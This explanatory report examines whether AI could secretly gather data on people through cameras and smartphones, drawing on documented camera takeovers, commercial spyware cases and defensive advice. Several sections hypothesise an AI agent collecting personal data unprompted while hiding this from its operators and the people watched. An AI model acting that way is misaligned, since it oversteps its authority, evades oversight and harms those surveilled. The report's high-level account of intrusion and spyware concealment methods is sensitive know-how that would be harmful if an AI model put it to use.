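# Whether a capable AI could secretly use everyday cameras and smartphones to gather data on people

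## What cameras and phones record, and what secret collection would require

Surveillance cameras and smartphones record people in streets, shops, offices and homes, and many can send their recordings over a network. An AI system with access to them could in principle work out where a person goes, whom they meet and what they say, without that person finding out. Whether a capable AI could do this depends partly on the technology and partly on who would want it. A person or a government might instruct the AI to do it, or the AI might do it without being told to.

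A capable AI could secretly use everyday cameras and smartphones to watch chosen people (targeted surveillance), and could gather data from any group of these devices that someone can already get into. "Secretly" here means that the people recorded do not know, though the camera's owner may. Governments and criminals broke into such devices before AI could help them, and AI can now do much of the sorting of what they find. Secretly watching a whole population (mass surveillance) would be much harder, because the devices have many owners and makers, and moving that much video costs money and leaves traces. The evidence is thinnest on whether an AI would start collecting data by itself.

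### From the lens to the owner's app

An IP camera sends its pictures over a computer network, often the internet. It contains a small computer whose built-in software, called firmware, compresses the pictures into a video stream. Anyone who can log in to the camera can watch that stream. This is normally the owner, but a stranger can also get in by using a factory password that nobody changed or a flaw in the firmware.

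Cameras in shops, offices and city systems usually send their video over the local network to a recorder, which stores days or weeks of it. Whoever administers the recorder can see everything on it, and often so can the firm that installed the system, because it kept a login for maintenance. If the stream isn't encrypted, other people on the same network may be able to watch too. Doorbell and home cameras more often send their video to the maker's servers. The company then holds the video, and some of its staff may be able to view it unless the system uses end-to-end encryption, in which only the owner's devices have the key.

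The footage finally reaches the app on the owner's phone. The app often connects to the camera through the maker's servers, so the same login works from anywhere in the world. A thief with the password, or a former partner who was never removed from the account, can see what the owner sees without any technical skill.

The person on camera does not learn who is watching at any point on this path. Some cameras have a small light that comes on during recording, but in many models the firmware controls the light, so an intruder who controls the firmware can turn it off. ABI Research's *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* credits two Chinese manufacturers, Hikvision and Dahua, with 70 percent of camera revenue. If that is even roughly right, a flaw in either company's firmware can expose a very large number of cameras at once.

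### What a phone gives away

A phone has more kinds of sensor than a camera, and most of them are better protected. Besides lenses and microphones, it has motion sensors that detect tilting and shaking, and it works out its location from satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone towers. The operating system, usually Google's Android or Apple's iOS, controls apps' access to these sensors. Its main safeguard is the app permission, which requires an app to get the user's consent before using the camera, microphone or location. The user can refuse, or allow access only while the app is open. Since 2020 on iPhones and 2021 on Android, a coloured dot or icon has also appeared on the screen whenever an app uses the camera or microphone.

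An app can usually read a phone's motion sensors without asking the user for permission. This matters mainly because the sensors can act as a side channel, a signal that reveals information it wasn't meant to carry, such as speech.

Permissions have two other limits. They control what an app can collect but not where the data goes next, so a weather app with a good reason to know the user's location can pass it on to a data broker, a company that buys and sells personal data. They also can't restrict software that has taken over the operating system. Spyware, which secretly collects data from a device and sends it to someone else, can ignore permissions and suppress the dot if it gains that much control.

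Some of what a phone reveals never passes through an app. The phone company has to know roughly where a phone is to deliver a call, and the police can pose as the phone company. Schneier on Security (2026), the blog of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, described FalcoNet, a device made by the Israeli firm Cognyte that imitates a phone tower and forces nearby phones to connect to it. According to the firm's contract with the state of Texas, officers can hide it in a vehicle or a backpack or attach it to a helicopter. It picks up every phone in the area, including those of people not suspected of anything, and no permission setting affects it.

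### How many devices there are

Nobody publishes a complete and current count of the world's cameras. An old but often repeated figure from the market research firm IHS Markit, reported by Samsel (2019) in *Study*, is 770 million installed surveillance cameras, about 54 percent of them in China, with more than a billion expected by 2021. ABI Research's *New Advancements in AI and Edge Computing Energize Commercial Video Surveillance Market* (2023) forecast only 1.2 billion for 2030, so either growth slowed sharply or the two firms count different things. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) gives over 600 million for China alone. About a billion worldwide is a reasonable rough estimate, though ABI's forecast covers the commercial market and may leave out many doorbell and nursery cameras.

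The counts per person are even less reliable. IHS Markit estimated that in 2018 there was one camera for every 4.1 people in China and one for every 4.6 in the United States, or about 24 and 22 per 100 people. Another survey that Samsel cites put the United States ahead, with 15.28 per 100 people to China's 14.36. The surveys disagree about each country by more than 6 cameras per 100 people, which is far more than the difference between the countries in either survey.

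The kind of camera people buy may matter more than the total number, because a cloud-connected camera gives one more company potential access to its pictures. Market research by Novaira, reported by Security World Market, found that Chinese sales fell in 2025 for the fourth year running, while the market in the United States and Canada grew 9.8 percent on demand for network cameras, software and cloud-connected systems.

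Smartphones are easier to count than cameras. Ericsson (2026), the Swedish maker of network equipment, put smartphone subscriptions at 7.47 billion at the end of 2025. Fewer people than that have a smartphone, because many hold several subscriptions and operators are slow to delete inactive ones. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, counts people instead. According to its 2026 figures, reported in the Greek outlet Newsbeast's *Mobile internet*, 4.6 billion people, or 56 percent of the world, went online on their own smartphone, and another 650 million used the mobile internet only on a borrowed or shared device.

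Phones therefore outnumber surveillance cameras by more than four to one, and nearly all phones have a microphone and at least two lenses. But a phone's lenses face a pocket or a table for most of the day, while a street camera always faces the street. A phone's location is usually more useful than its pictures for tracking someone's movements.

### Four requirements, four routes, three cases

Secret collection requires four things at once: access to the data, the ability to interpret it, a way to keep the collection concealed, and a person or system that wants the result. Interpretation matters because a month of video from a car park is useless until somebody finds the right car. Different parties lack different requirements. A stalker has the motive and perhaps one camera, while a city police force may have thousands of cameras and nobody free to watch them.

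How hard secret collection is to conceal depends on who is doing it. An intruder has to move video out of a device or network without permission, which is called exfiltration. Video files are large, and the network's records can show when a camera starts sending them to an unfamiliar address. A company or agency that already receives the video doesn't face this obstacle, because it can run new software on the video without sending it anywhere else.

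Access itself can come about in four ways:

- Breaking in. The intruder uses a stolen password or an exploit, a program or input that uses a software flaw to gain access the owner did not grant. The takeover of Tehran's cameras was a break-in, and so is the work of NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware helps governments get into phones.
- Buying. Data brokers sell phone locations, and the buyer never touches a phone.
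- Being the installed service. The AI is the assistant on the phone, or the analysis software that comes with the camera, and receives the data because that is its job.
- Legal order. An official requires a company to hand over data or to open a line. Schneier, in *AI and Spying*, a law-journal essay of 2025, gives the example of CALEA, an American law that makes it easier for the police to listen to phone calls.

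Who knows about the collection depends on how the data is obtained. If someone hacks a device skilfully, neither its owner nor the people recorded know. When a broker sells location data, the app's maker knows, and the phone's owner may have agreed to it in the terms of service. The owner of a doorbell camera chose the service that analyses its video, but the neighbours and the postman did not. When a legal order requires a company to hand over data, the company knows, but a court may forbid it to tell the customer. A secure phone or a camera with up-to-date firmware therefore protects well against hackers but very little against the other methods.

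Whose purpose the AI serves matters just as much. An individual may use it, such as a criminal who asks a model for help getting into a camera or searching stolen footage. An institution such as a ministry, a police force or a chain of shops may run it day and night on data it already holds. Or an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to plan and carry out many steps with little or no human help, may gather data on people without being told to, perhaps because the data would be useful for some other job.

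These cases call for different evidence. An institution usually has access already, so the relevant evidence is how well the AI interprets the data and what the law allows. An agent acting without instruction would have to find access itself and hide its activity from its operators as well as from the people it watched. If a model breaks into a camera when a tester asks it to, that is evidence that it has the skill to do so unasked, but not that it would ever try to.

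### Human attention as the old limit

AI most directly affects interpretation, and Schneier explained why in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, published on Schneier on Security in December 2023. He asks the reader to imagine hiring a private detective. A detective hired to spy on someone plants a microphone or taps a phone, and reports what the target said. One hired for surveillance reports where the target went, whom they talked to and what they bought.

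Schneier argues that surveillance in this sense became cheap years ago, because phones, payment cards and apps routinely log people's activity and companies keep the logs. An analyst can search these past records without a suspect in mind. One of his examples is a search for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came on again an hour later moving apart, which suggests a secret meeting. Spying remained more expensive because somebody had to listen to the hours of talk a wiretap produces. Language models can do that work by summarizing an hour's meeting in a page or sorting millions of conversations by topic.

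Schneier's argument is persuasive about the direction of change, but it includes no measurements. He grants that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, but replies that people do too, and that software can run in millions of copies. That reply is less convincing for anyone who has to be right about one particular person than for an agency that wants leads and can tolerate some false ones. He also writes that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are always listening and that the conversations "just aren't being saved yet". These assistants do listen constantly for a wake word, but they normally transmit only what follows it. The microphones are already in people's homes, but collecting ordinary conversation would still require the maker to change how the assistant works or someone to hack it.

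Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had already made the point about human labour for cameras in June 2019, in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019). He wrote that video had become cheap to gather but was still expensive to monitor. Nobody looked at most of it, and guards watched live screens badly. He cites Justice Department experts who found that after only 20 minutes most people's attention had fallen well below an acceptable level. The cameras also had many different owners, so following one person from camera to camera took a lot of work. People's movements were therefore recorded but "practically obscure", a phrase Stanley takes from a 1989 Supreme Court decision. He expected the cost of monitoring and the scattered ownership to protect people less as software took over the watching and cities linked private cameras to police networks.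 Schneier agreed at the time, writing in *AI Has Made Video Surveillance Automated and Terrifying* on Schneier on Security that computers can watch all the video without distraction, fatigue, training or pay.

Stanley acknowledged the software's limits. In 2019 computers still struggled with re-identification, or recognising the same person or vehicle across different cameras, though a human watching a row of monitors would have had little trouble with it. In a summary for the ACLU of Florida, he predicted that many or most of the products would prove unreliable or bogus, and that this often would not stop people from using them. His assessment predates today's vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video in ordinary language. These models blur Schneier's distinction. A street camera without sound used to provide only surveillance, a record of who went where. Software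 that can describe what two people on a bench are doing, and how they seem to feel about each other, provides some of the information that once required an eavesdropper.

Even an AI that could review footage with little effort would still need access to the cameras. Each of the four requirements has its own kind of evidence. The evidence on access comes from investigations of hacked cameras and phones, and from tests and real attacks in which AI systems did some of the breaking in. Trials on footage and sensor data measure how much AI can interpret. The evidence on concealment, and on the resources needed to watch every camera, is mostly calculation. The nearest thing to evidence about an AI's own motives is the record of incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions. Field studies describe places where institutions already run such systems on the public, and statutes and court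 cases show what the law has managed to prevent.

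## Documented takeovers of cameras

### Tehran

Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years before the air strike that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, according to the Financial Times. The News' *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), which carries the newspaper's account, reports that the pictures went in encrypted form to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. One camera near Pasteur Street, where Khamenei had his offices, happened to show where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Algorithms added details to a file on each guard, including his address, hours of duty, route to work and the official he usually protected. Intelligence officers call such a file a "pattern of life". With enough of these files, an analyst can estimate where an official is from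 the movements of the people around him.

The cameras were one of hundreds of sources. Israel had also "deeply penetrated" the mobile phone networks, though the account does not specify whether this gave it the content of calls or only the phones' locations. On the day of the strike, Israel disrupted parts of about a dozen phone towers near Pasteur Street, so that anyone calling to warn the guards would have got a busy signal. The planners still wanted more than electronic evidence, and the CIA supplied a human source who confirmed that the meeting was going ahead.

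This account relies entirely on sources the Financial Times does not name. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026), an Associated Press report, relies on two unnamed sources, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation. It closely matches the Financial Times account, including the detail about the parked cars, but the two reports may share some sources. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the Associated Press, and the CIA declined to comment to the Financial Times.

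Iranian officials had made a similar claim before the killing. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that all the cameras at the city's intersections were in Israel's hands. Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary also said that Israel had used the cameras in June 2025 to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. As Iran International noted that November, the officials published no technical details, and a politician may find it easier to blame cameras than informers. Still, both sides say that Israel had access to the cameras, so it very probably had access to many of them. The claims that it had access to nearly all of them, and for years, depend on the unnamed sources.

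Iran knew that its cameras were insecure. An exile group had leaked footage from Tehran's Evin prison in 2021, and in 2022 another group said it had hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city. Iran had installed tens of thousands of cameras in response to protests, and it kept using them.

Nobody has published how Israel got into the Tehran cameras. Matt Brown, a researcher who takes cameras apart to find their flaws, suspects that they were on a private network with no direct connection to the internet. He told Scientific American (*The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*) that entering such a network is the hard part. Cameras inside often have no password, because their designers assumed that no outsider would reach them. An intelligence agency can also buy the same models and search them for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the maker.

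Neither news report says that AI broke into anything. They say software sorted the data, partly through social network analysis, a mathematical method that Israel used on billions of data points to find unexpected centres of decision-making. This sorting works best in peacetime because, as cybersecurity analyst Tom Uren pointed out in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (2026), a record of people's routines loses its value once bombs fall and they abandon those routines. Iran also shut down the internet nationwide about four hours into the attack.

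### Cameras along military routes

The evidence that Russia uses hacked cameras is firmer, because intelligence services have described the practice under their own names. In July 2026 the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, published a warning titled *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden*. They wrote that at least one Russian intelligence service was systematically spying through IP cameras in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries, and Ukraine. It used image-recognition software to identify military vehicles and their loads in the pictures. It thereby learned about transport routes, arms deliveries to Ukraine and, in some cases, the positions of Ukrainian soldiers, which Russian forces then used to try to kill them. The Dutch services had not seen Russia use the pictures for attacks outside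 Ukraine.

The break-ins needed little skill. The intruders found cameras through ordinary internet search services, then exploited default passwords, old firmware and unchanged factory settings. NL Times' *Dutch spy agencies* (2026) reported that some of the cameras belonged to businesses and that the agencies warned firms along the routes. The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks* reports that the number of cameras hacked in the Netherlands was small and that Moscow has repeatedly denied hacking Western countries.

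The services did not say how long the Dutch cameras had been open to Russia. A related campaign began as early as March 2022, according to CISA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), a joint warning from agencies in eleven countries. It attributes the campaign to a unit of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. In a sample of more than 10,000 cameras that the unit tried to access, 81 percent of the attempts were in Ukraine, 9.9 percent in Romania and 4 percent in Poland. The agencies give no success rate. When an attempt worked, the camera returned a still picture and some technical details, enough to show whether it faced a place such as a railway station. The unit also watched traffic cameras open to the public, which required no break-in.

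The Dutch warning is relevant to what AI adds because it describes a state already using image recognition to select the pictures that matter from hacked cameras. It includes no accuracy figures, however, and recognising a tank on a lorry is easier than picking out one particular person in a crowd.

Iran has also targeted cameras in Israel and the Gulf states. *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026), by the security company Check Point, describes a surge of attempts to break into them from 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The attackers looked for five flaws in Hikvision and Dahua products. Fixes were available for all five, and the oldest flaw dated from 2017, so the attackers evidently expected to find cameras that had not been updated in nine years. Check Point thinks the purpose was to see where missiles had landed and perhaps to choose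 targets. In June 2025, Iran reportedly took control of a street camera facing Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science just before a missile hit the building.

### The DJI Romo robot vacuums

A case from February 2026 did involve an AI tool, though news coverage has tended to exaggerate the tool's role. Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to steer his new robot vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a PlayStation controller. He ended up with access to roughly 7,000 Romos in 24 countries, each with a camera and a microphone. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented the episode as an AI "cyber nightmare".

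Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, which reproduces The Verge's original report, describes how Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to work out how DJI's devices and servers exchange messages, and built his own remote-control app. He then extracted the private token from his own vacuum, a digital key that authorizes its holder to see that vacuum's data, and logged in with it. The servers were right to accept the token, but they sent him everyone's messages because they had no rule limiting a logged-in user to their own device, as DroneXL (2026) explains.

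The other vacuums therefore had no protection for the AI to defeat. The AI did the decoding, which is slow and specialised work, for a man who says he is not a security professional. DJI told DroneDJ (2026) that its own staff had identified the flaw in late January and that two independent researchers had later reported it.

Azdoufal's demonstration was also narrower than the headlines suggest. On 10 February, with a reporter watching, his laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 messages from them. Using only the serial number of a vacuum owned by one of the reporter's colleagues, he could see that it was cleaning the living room and produce an accurate floor plan of the home. He could not show that vacuum's video, because DJI had already blocked access to other people's cameras and microphones. The reporter saw live pictures only from Azdoufal's own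 living room, though Azdoufal says he had tested live viewing earlier with a friend.

DJI concedes that strangers could in theory have viewed live video, but says this was extremely rare and that nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". The figure of 7,000 is best read as the number of homes whose devices anyone with a valid token could have accessed through the server.

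The case became public because Azdoufal posted about it online as he worked and told journalists. DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the problem, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed the reporter thousands of vacuums that were still responding. The first repair, on 8 February, had missed some of the servers, and a second followed on 10 February. Owners did not have to do anything to receive the second repair. Before then, they could not have protected themselves with a strong password or a careful set-up at home.

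### Cameras hacked for money, and the Verkada breach

In the largest recent criminal case, South Korean police announced on 30 November 2025 that they had caught four people who had hacked about 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses. Yoon (2025), in *120,000 private cameras hacked, used to record sexual content*, reports that the suspects hacked 63,000, 70,000, 15,000 and 136 cameras. These add up to more than 148,000, so some of the suspects probably hacked the same cameras. According to the BBC report in Nile Post's *Over 120,000 home cameras hacked for 'sexploitation' footage* (2025), they worked separately and exploited weaknesses such as simple passwords. If several of them independently hacked the same cameras, those cameras were easy to find and enter.

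Asia Business Daily's *120,000 IP Cameras Hacked and Footage Sold* (2025) reported that the suspect accused of hacking 63,000 cameras made 545 videos and sold them to foreign websites for about 35 million won ($23,800). According to TechCentral.ie, the suspect accused of hacking 70,000 made 648 videos and earned about half as much. Together they supplied more than 60 percent of what one illegal site had published in the past year, which suggests that they went undetected for months. Police also arrested three people suspected of buying and viewing the footage.

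Each man produced fewer than one video for every hundred cameras he hacked, and the first earned less than 40 cents per camera. The figures do not show why they made so few videos, and many of the cameras may have faced shop counters or empty rooms. But somebody had to look through the footage to find what would sell, and the effort this took may have protected victims of this sort of crime more than their passwords did. Software that could search 63,000 streams for a particular kind of scene would remove much of that work.

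An intruder can reach many cameras at once by breaking into the platform that manages them. In March 2021 hackers got into an administrator-level account at Verkada, an American company that sells cloud-connected cameras to organisations. Through it they entered the company's central platform, which gave them access to more than 150,000 live cameras, according to the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency. These included cameras in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. Verkada has said that the intruders viewed the cameras of only 97 of its 6,000 customers, SecurityWeek reported. Both figures can be right, because the hackers did not necessarily view every camera they could access.

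The hackers spent many hours in the system without anyone trying to stop them, and took several gigabytes of video, screenshots and customer details. They then revealed the breach themselves by giving recorded video to the media, according to Security Today's *Verkada to pay $2.95M for security failures leading to breaches*. In an earlier breach, in December 2020, someone installed malicious software in Verkada's cloud systems, and the company took three weeks to notice. Consultants then advised better monitoring, but according to the FTC's complaint, which the National Law Review summarises, Verkada had not followed the advice when the later hackers broke in.

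### How many cameras are open to strangers

Surveys of the internet give a partial measure of how common such weaknesses are, which case reports cannot do. *Nearly 22,000 Live Cameras With No Login Required* (Zukas, 2026) describes one by Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software. In May 2026 the company examined an existing index of devices that respond on the public internet. It counted more than three million cameras and recorders, of which 21,786 showed live video to anyone who opened the right address. Most of these open cameras were on home and mobile internet connections.

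Zukas calls the count of 21,786 a minimum, because the survey tried no passwords and so missed every camera that still accepts the default password printed in its manual. The count may also be inflated by cameras that people leave open on purpose, such as those broadcasting a beach or a bird feeder. The survey opened no feeds, so it could not separate these from cameras in bedrooms. A year earlier, the security firm Bitsight scanned the internet and found over 40,000 open cameras, about 14,000 of them in the United States (Cruz, 2025, *Bitsight Identifies Thousands of Security Cameras Openly Accessible on the Internet*). The two surveys' methods differ too much for the lower number to show an improvement.

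Paul Marrapese, a security engineer, gave the Associated Press a much higher figure, saying that a scan in 2026 had found nearly three million "unprotected" feeds. That is close to Zukas's total for all cameras that respond to a scan, most of which at least ask for a password. If the two scans counted roughly the same devices, "unprotected" is too strong a word for most of them, although a password like "1234" offers little protection.

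Three million cameras are roughly 0.3 percent of the world's surveillance cameras, which number about a billion. An intruder who relied on cameras that respond directly on the internet would miss nearly all the others. But these surveys do not measure the whole risk, because they can miss devices that communicate only through their maker's servers, as the Romo does, and cameras on a closed city network like the one Brown suspects in Tehran. The Verkada intruders reached cameras through the company's central platform.

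### Why cameras are weak, and what protects them

Cheap equipment is a large part of the problem. Zukas found that 27.1 percent of one class of budget recorders on the internet could be accessed without a login, compared with 0.06 percent of Hikvision cameras. Hikvision has required buyers to set a password since about 2015, and Dahua later did the same. Many low-cost products still come with a fixed password, and newer laws against default passwords do not change equipment that is already installed. In *How IP cameras become South Korea's quiet privacy risk*, Jo (2025) blames loose rules as well as weak passwords and cheap devices.

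Many brands also share the same software. In 2019 Marrapese found serious flaws in millions of cameras, baby monitors and doorbells that were sold under dozens of names but came from a few Chinese manufacturers. To make set-up easy, the maker's servers connected the owner's phone to the camera once the owner typed in a number printed on the device. Marrapese could find devices by these numbers, and on some of them a further flaw gave him full control without the password. The number is permanent, so an owner who learned that a stranger had it could only replace the camera.

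A camera may then stay in place for many years without an update. People notice when a phone or laptop needs an update because they look at its screen every day. A camera has no screen, and it keeps sending a good picture even when its firmware is unsafe. Some manufacturers stop issuing fixes while their products are still in use, and others never issue any. The nine-year-old flaw that Iranian hackers were still trying in 2026 is public and has a fix, but many devices have evidently not installed it.

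With cloud accounts, the maker can repair all its customers' cameras at once, as DJI eventually did, and the cameras do not have to accept connections from strangers. But one administrator's login, or one missing check on a server, can give an intruder access to every camera the company has sold. A small shop with a Verkada camera had a better-maintained device than most, but it still depended on how well Verkada guarded its own accounts.

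Based on the weaknesses they found, the Dutch services advise owners to use a unique password with a second login step, install updates regularly, and choose a camera whose maker promises several years of security support. They also recommend making the camera unreachable directly from the internet and keeping it on a separate part of the network from other devices. An owner who wants to view the camera from elsewhere can first connect to the home or office network through a VPN, an encrypted private connection. Check Point adds that administrators should restrict where cameras may send data and watch for unusual outgoing connections.

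Limiting what a camera can see works even if all the other recommendations fail. The Dutch services suggest turning it away from public roads and loading areas, and blurring sensitive parts of the picture. Hackers would have seen much less through the camera near Pasteur Street if it had pointed a little to one side.

Cloud camera companies have to provide much of the protection themselves. A company needs to check that each login can reach only its own devices, limit what administrators can open, and keep and review access records. End-to-end encryption would go further, because someone who stole a company account could not decode the video. It would also prevent the company from analysing video on its servers, which is often a feature it sells.

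Newer cameras make intrusions more serious because they analyse pictures themselves. Brown found more than 150 automatic licence-plate readers openly transmitting each passing car's plate, make and model along with the video. Some surveillance cameras send a digital representation of each face in the same way. An intruder who reaches such a camera receives searchable information and needs little AI to interpret it.

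### What the case reports leave out

A takeover is documented only if somebody discovers it and makes it public. In the Romo and Verkada cases, the people with access announced it themselves. Unnamed officials described the Tehran operation after it had served its purpose, and intelligence services and police uncovered the Russian and Korean cases. None of these cases shows any sign that an owner noticed something wrong with a camera. Some owners of Ecovacs robot vacuums did notice in 2024, but only because the hackers used the machines to chase pets and shout racist abuse. Quiet intruders give no such warning, so the published cases probably over-represent people who were careless, boastful or honest. The number of successful secret takeovers is unknown, and counting the known ones does not give an estimate.

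The number of hijacked cameras can overstate the amount of spying, because many intruders have no interest in the pictures. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and recorders by trying a short list of factory passwords, and its operators used them to flood other computers with traffic. Similar attacks continue. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks hacking attempts, traced one to a video recorder in Spain with eight cameras attached. A stranger could probably have watched all eight, but the attack made no use of the video.

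In November 2026 the security firm Huntress found that intruders had entered the networks of 13 organisations through GeoVision surveillance systems. The intruders wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. TechRadar's *Hackers are using security cameras to break into corporate networks* explains that they used the camera systems only to get into the networks and ran the mining on Windows computers.

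## What investigations of phones have found

Taking over a phone is much harder than taking over a cheap camera. A phone has no factory password to try, and it normally doesn't accept connections from strangers on the internet. Governments have paid spyware companies millions to break into phones, and since 2025 criminals have used stolen and leaked tools to break into ordinary people's phones. Outsiders also get a lot of phone data, especially location, without breaking in.

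### A phone's defences and what has got past them

Every app on a phone runs in a sandbox, a sealed area with its own storage, so a malicious game cannot open the user's WhatsApp messages. To get out, an intruder needs an exploit chain, a series of exploits in which each makes the next possible. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes the usual order. A flaw in the browser lets the intruder's code run when a page loads, other flaws let it out of the browser's sandbox, and a last one gives it control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. At that point neither the sandbox nor the app permissions can restrict it. Chains are expensive to build, and fixing one flaw can break the whole chain.

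Persuading the user to install an app and grant it permissions is cheaper. Apple and Google review apps partly to prevent this, and Apple rejected more than 22,000 submissions in 2025 for undisclosed features. UltraMob, spyware made by the Italian surveillance company Robco, passed Apple's review. BGR's *This Malware App Was On The iOS App Store* reports that it stayed in Apple's store from April to September 2026, disguised as an app for checking call quality. Once the user entered an activation code, it could record through the microphone, track the phone's location and copy contacts and photos. Apple's reviewers probably never saw those functions, because they did not have the code.

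UltraMob had fewer than 5,000 downloads, and the researchers who found it could not confirm that anyone had activated it. According to The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026), it was aimed at Italian users. The Android version could also use the camera. However, it never appeared on Google Play, and Robco's customers had to lure people to fake websites to install it. AV-Comparatives' *Mobile Security Review 2026* (2026) rates the risk of malware as relatively low from Google Play but much higher in China, where many people use other app stores and phones usually lack Google's malware scanner.

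App review cannot stop malware that is installed on a phone before it is sold. According to Denar.mk's *Предупредување*, the security company Kaspersky found that the number of Android devices with factory-installed malware more than doubled between November 2025 and October 2026. Kaspersky found one family, Keenadu, on more than 220,000 devices. Keenadu waits about two and a half months after the device first goes online before it downloads the parts that steal data or click on advertisements. A factory reset rarely removes this kind of malware, because the malware is part of the firmware.

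Spyware has also hidden the coloured dot that appears when an iPhone's camera or microphone is on. *How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators* (Avraham and Ke, 2026) analyses a sample of Predator, commercial spyware from the company Intellexa. Normally one part of the operating system notifies another that a sensor is active, and the second part draws the dot. Predator intercepts the notification, so neither the green camera dot nor the orange microphone dot appears, and the phone otherwise works as usual. Predator needs full control of the phone to do this, and ordinary apps cannot do it, as Smalley points out in *Research*.

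Avraham and Ke studied the code rather than a victim's phone, but the code has no other obvious purpose. They also found that the module for recording internet calls does not hide the dot itself, so an operator who forgot to turn on the hiding function first could alert the victim. Even when the dot works, it only warns of live recording and does not appear when spyware copies old photos.

Installing updates quickly is probably the most useful defence for most people. By the release of iOS 26.3, Apple had fixed all six flaws used by DarkSword, an iPhone exploit kit (a package of exploit chains with code that picks the right one for each phone). But iVerify (2026), which sells phone security, estimated in March that up to 270 million devices were still running versions that DarkSword could attack. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) reports that WhatsApp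 moved at the end of November to require all users with a vulnerable version to update over the following weeks, whether or not their phones show signs of an attack.

Schneier (2026) wrote in *DarkSword Malware* in May that devices were safe if their owners patched them regularly. This was good advice about DarkSword, but in November Roshan and Stein found attackers' code that selects another kit, GhostWave, for iPhones that already have the DarkSword fixes. The code also refers to an exploit for iOS 26.3, but the exploit file was missing, so nobody but the attackers knows whether it works.

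Apple has tried to make whole classes of flaws useless to attackers with Memory Integrity Enforcement, which it introduced on the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Many exploits work by making a program read or write a part of memory it should not touch. On these phones, the chip gives each block of memory a secret tag and stops a program that tries to use the block with the wrong tag. DarkSword and another exploit kit, Coruna, attack versions of iOS older than the one the iPhone 17 came with, so their success is not evidence against the new protection. The protection does not guard against an app that the user has willingly installed.

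People at special risk can turn on Lockdown Mode, which blocks most message attachments, link previews and some web functions that attackers often exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) found that Coruna checks for this mode and stops if it is on. Apple said in March 2026 that it knew of no successful commercial spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, though it might have missed one. Few people use the mode, because it makes a phone less convenient.

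### Spyware sold to governments

Most public knowledge of commercial spyware comes from a few groups that examine the phones of people who suspect an attack. In 2021 Amnesty International's Security Lab examined 67 phones whose numbers were on a leaked list of people thought to interest customers of NSO Group. It found NSO's Pegasus spyware on 23 of them and signs of an attempt on 14 more. The owners included journalists, activists and lawyers. Pegasus can copy messages, photos and location history, and turn on the microphone and camera. It remains in use. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed another infection in October 2026 while investigating cases linked to Belgrade.

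Graphite, made by the Israeli company Paragon, has similar customers. In January 2025 WhatsApp notified roughly 90 people, including journalists, that they had been targeted with Graphite. That June the Citizen Lab found traces of it on the iPhones of two European journalists. According to The Hacker News, the attack used a zero-click flaw in Apple's Messages app, so being careful about links would not have protected the journalists.

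The best evidence on price comes from WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO. According to testimony, the standard price for European governments between 2018 and 2020 was about $7 million for access to 15 phones at a time. That is nearly $470,000 per phone, but a customer could stop monitoring one phone and switch to another, so the cost per victim may have been much lower. At such prices a government can watch a few dozen opponents but hardly a whole city, unless AI makes exploits much cheaper to build.

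Limiting the number of victims also helps the makers keep their exploits secret, because researchers are less likely to capture an exploit that few people see. When researchers do capture one, Apple or Google fixes the flaw and the company has to find or buy another. Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* (2025) explains that Intellexa sent targets links that worked only once to reduce this risk.

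Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*, which covers Amnesty's study of leaked Intellexa material, reports that the company could see into its customers' live surveillance operations. Employees of a private company abroad might therefore have been able to see data from a person whose phone was infected by one government's police. In a news release quoted by The Hacker News (2025), an Amnesty technologist said that this kind of direct involvement could expose a spyware company to claims of liability for abuses.

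The leaked material described a system called Aladdin that infected a phone when its owner merely viewed an advertisement. In October 2026 the Citizen Lab showed that spyware from a different company, the Israeli firm Candiru, had reached people working for the broadcaster Al Jazeera in this way. Another Israeli company, Discover-Tech, placed the ads. The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) calls the case the first public confirmation of zero-click spyware delivered through targeted ads.

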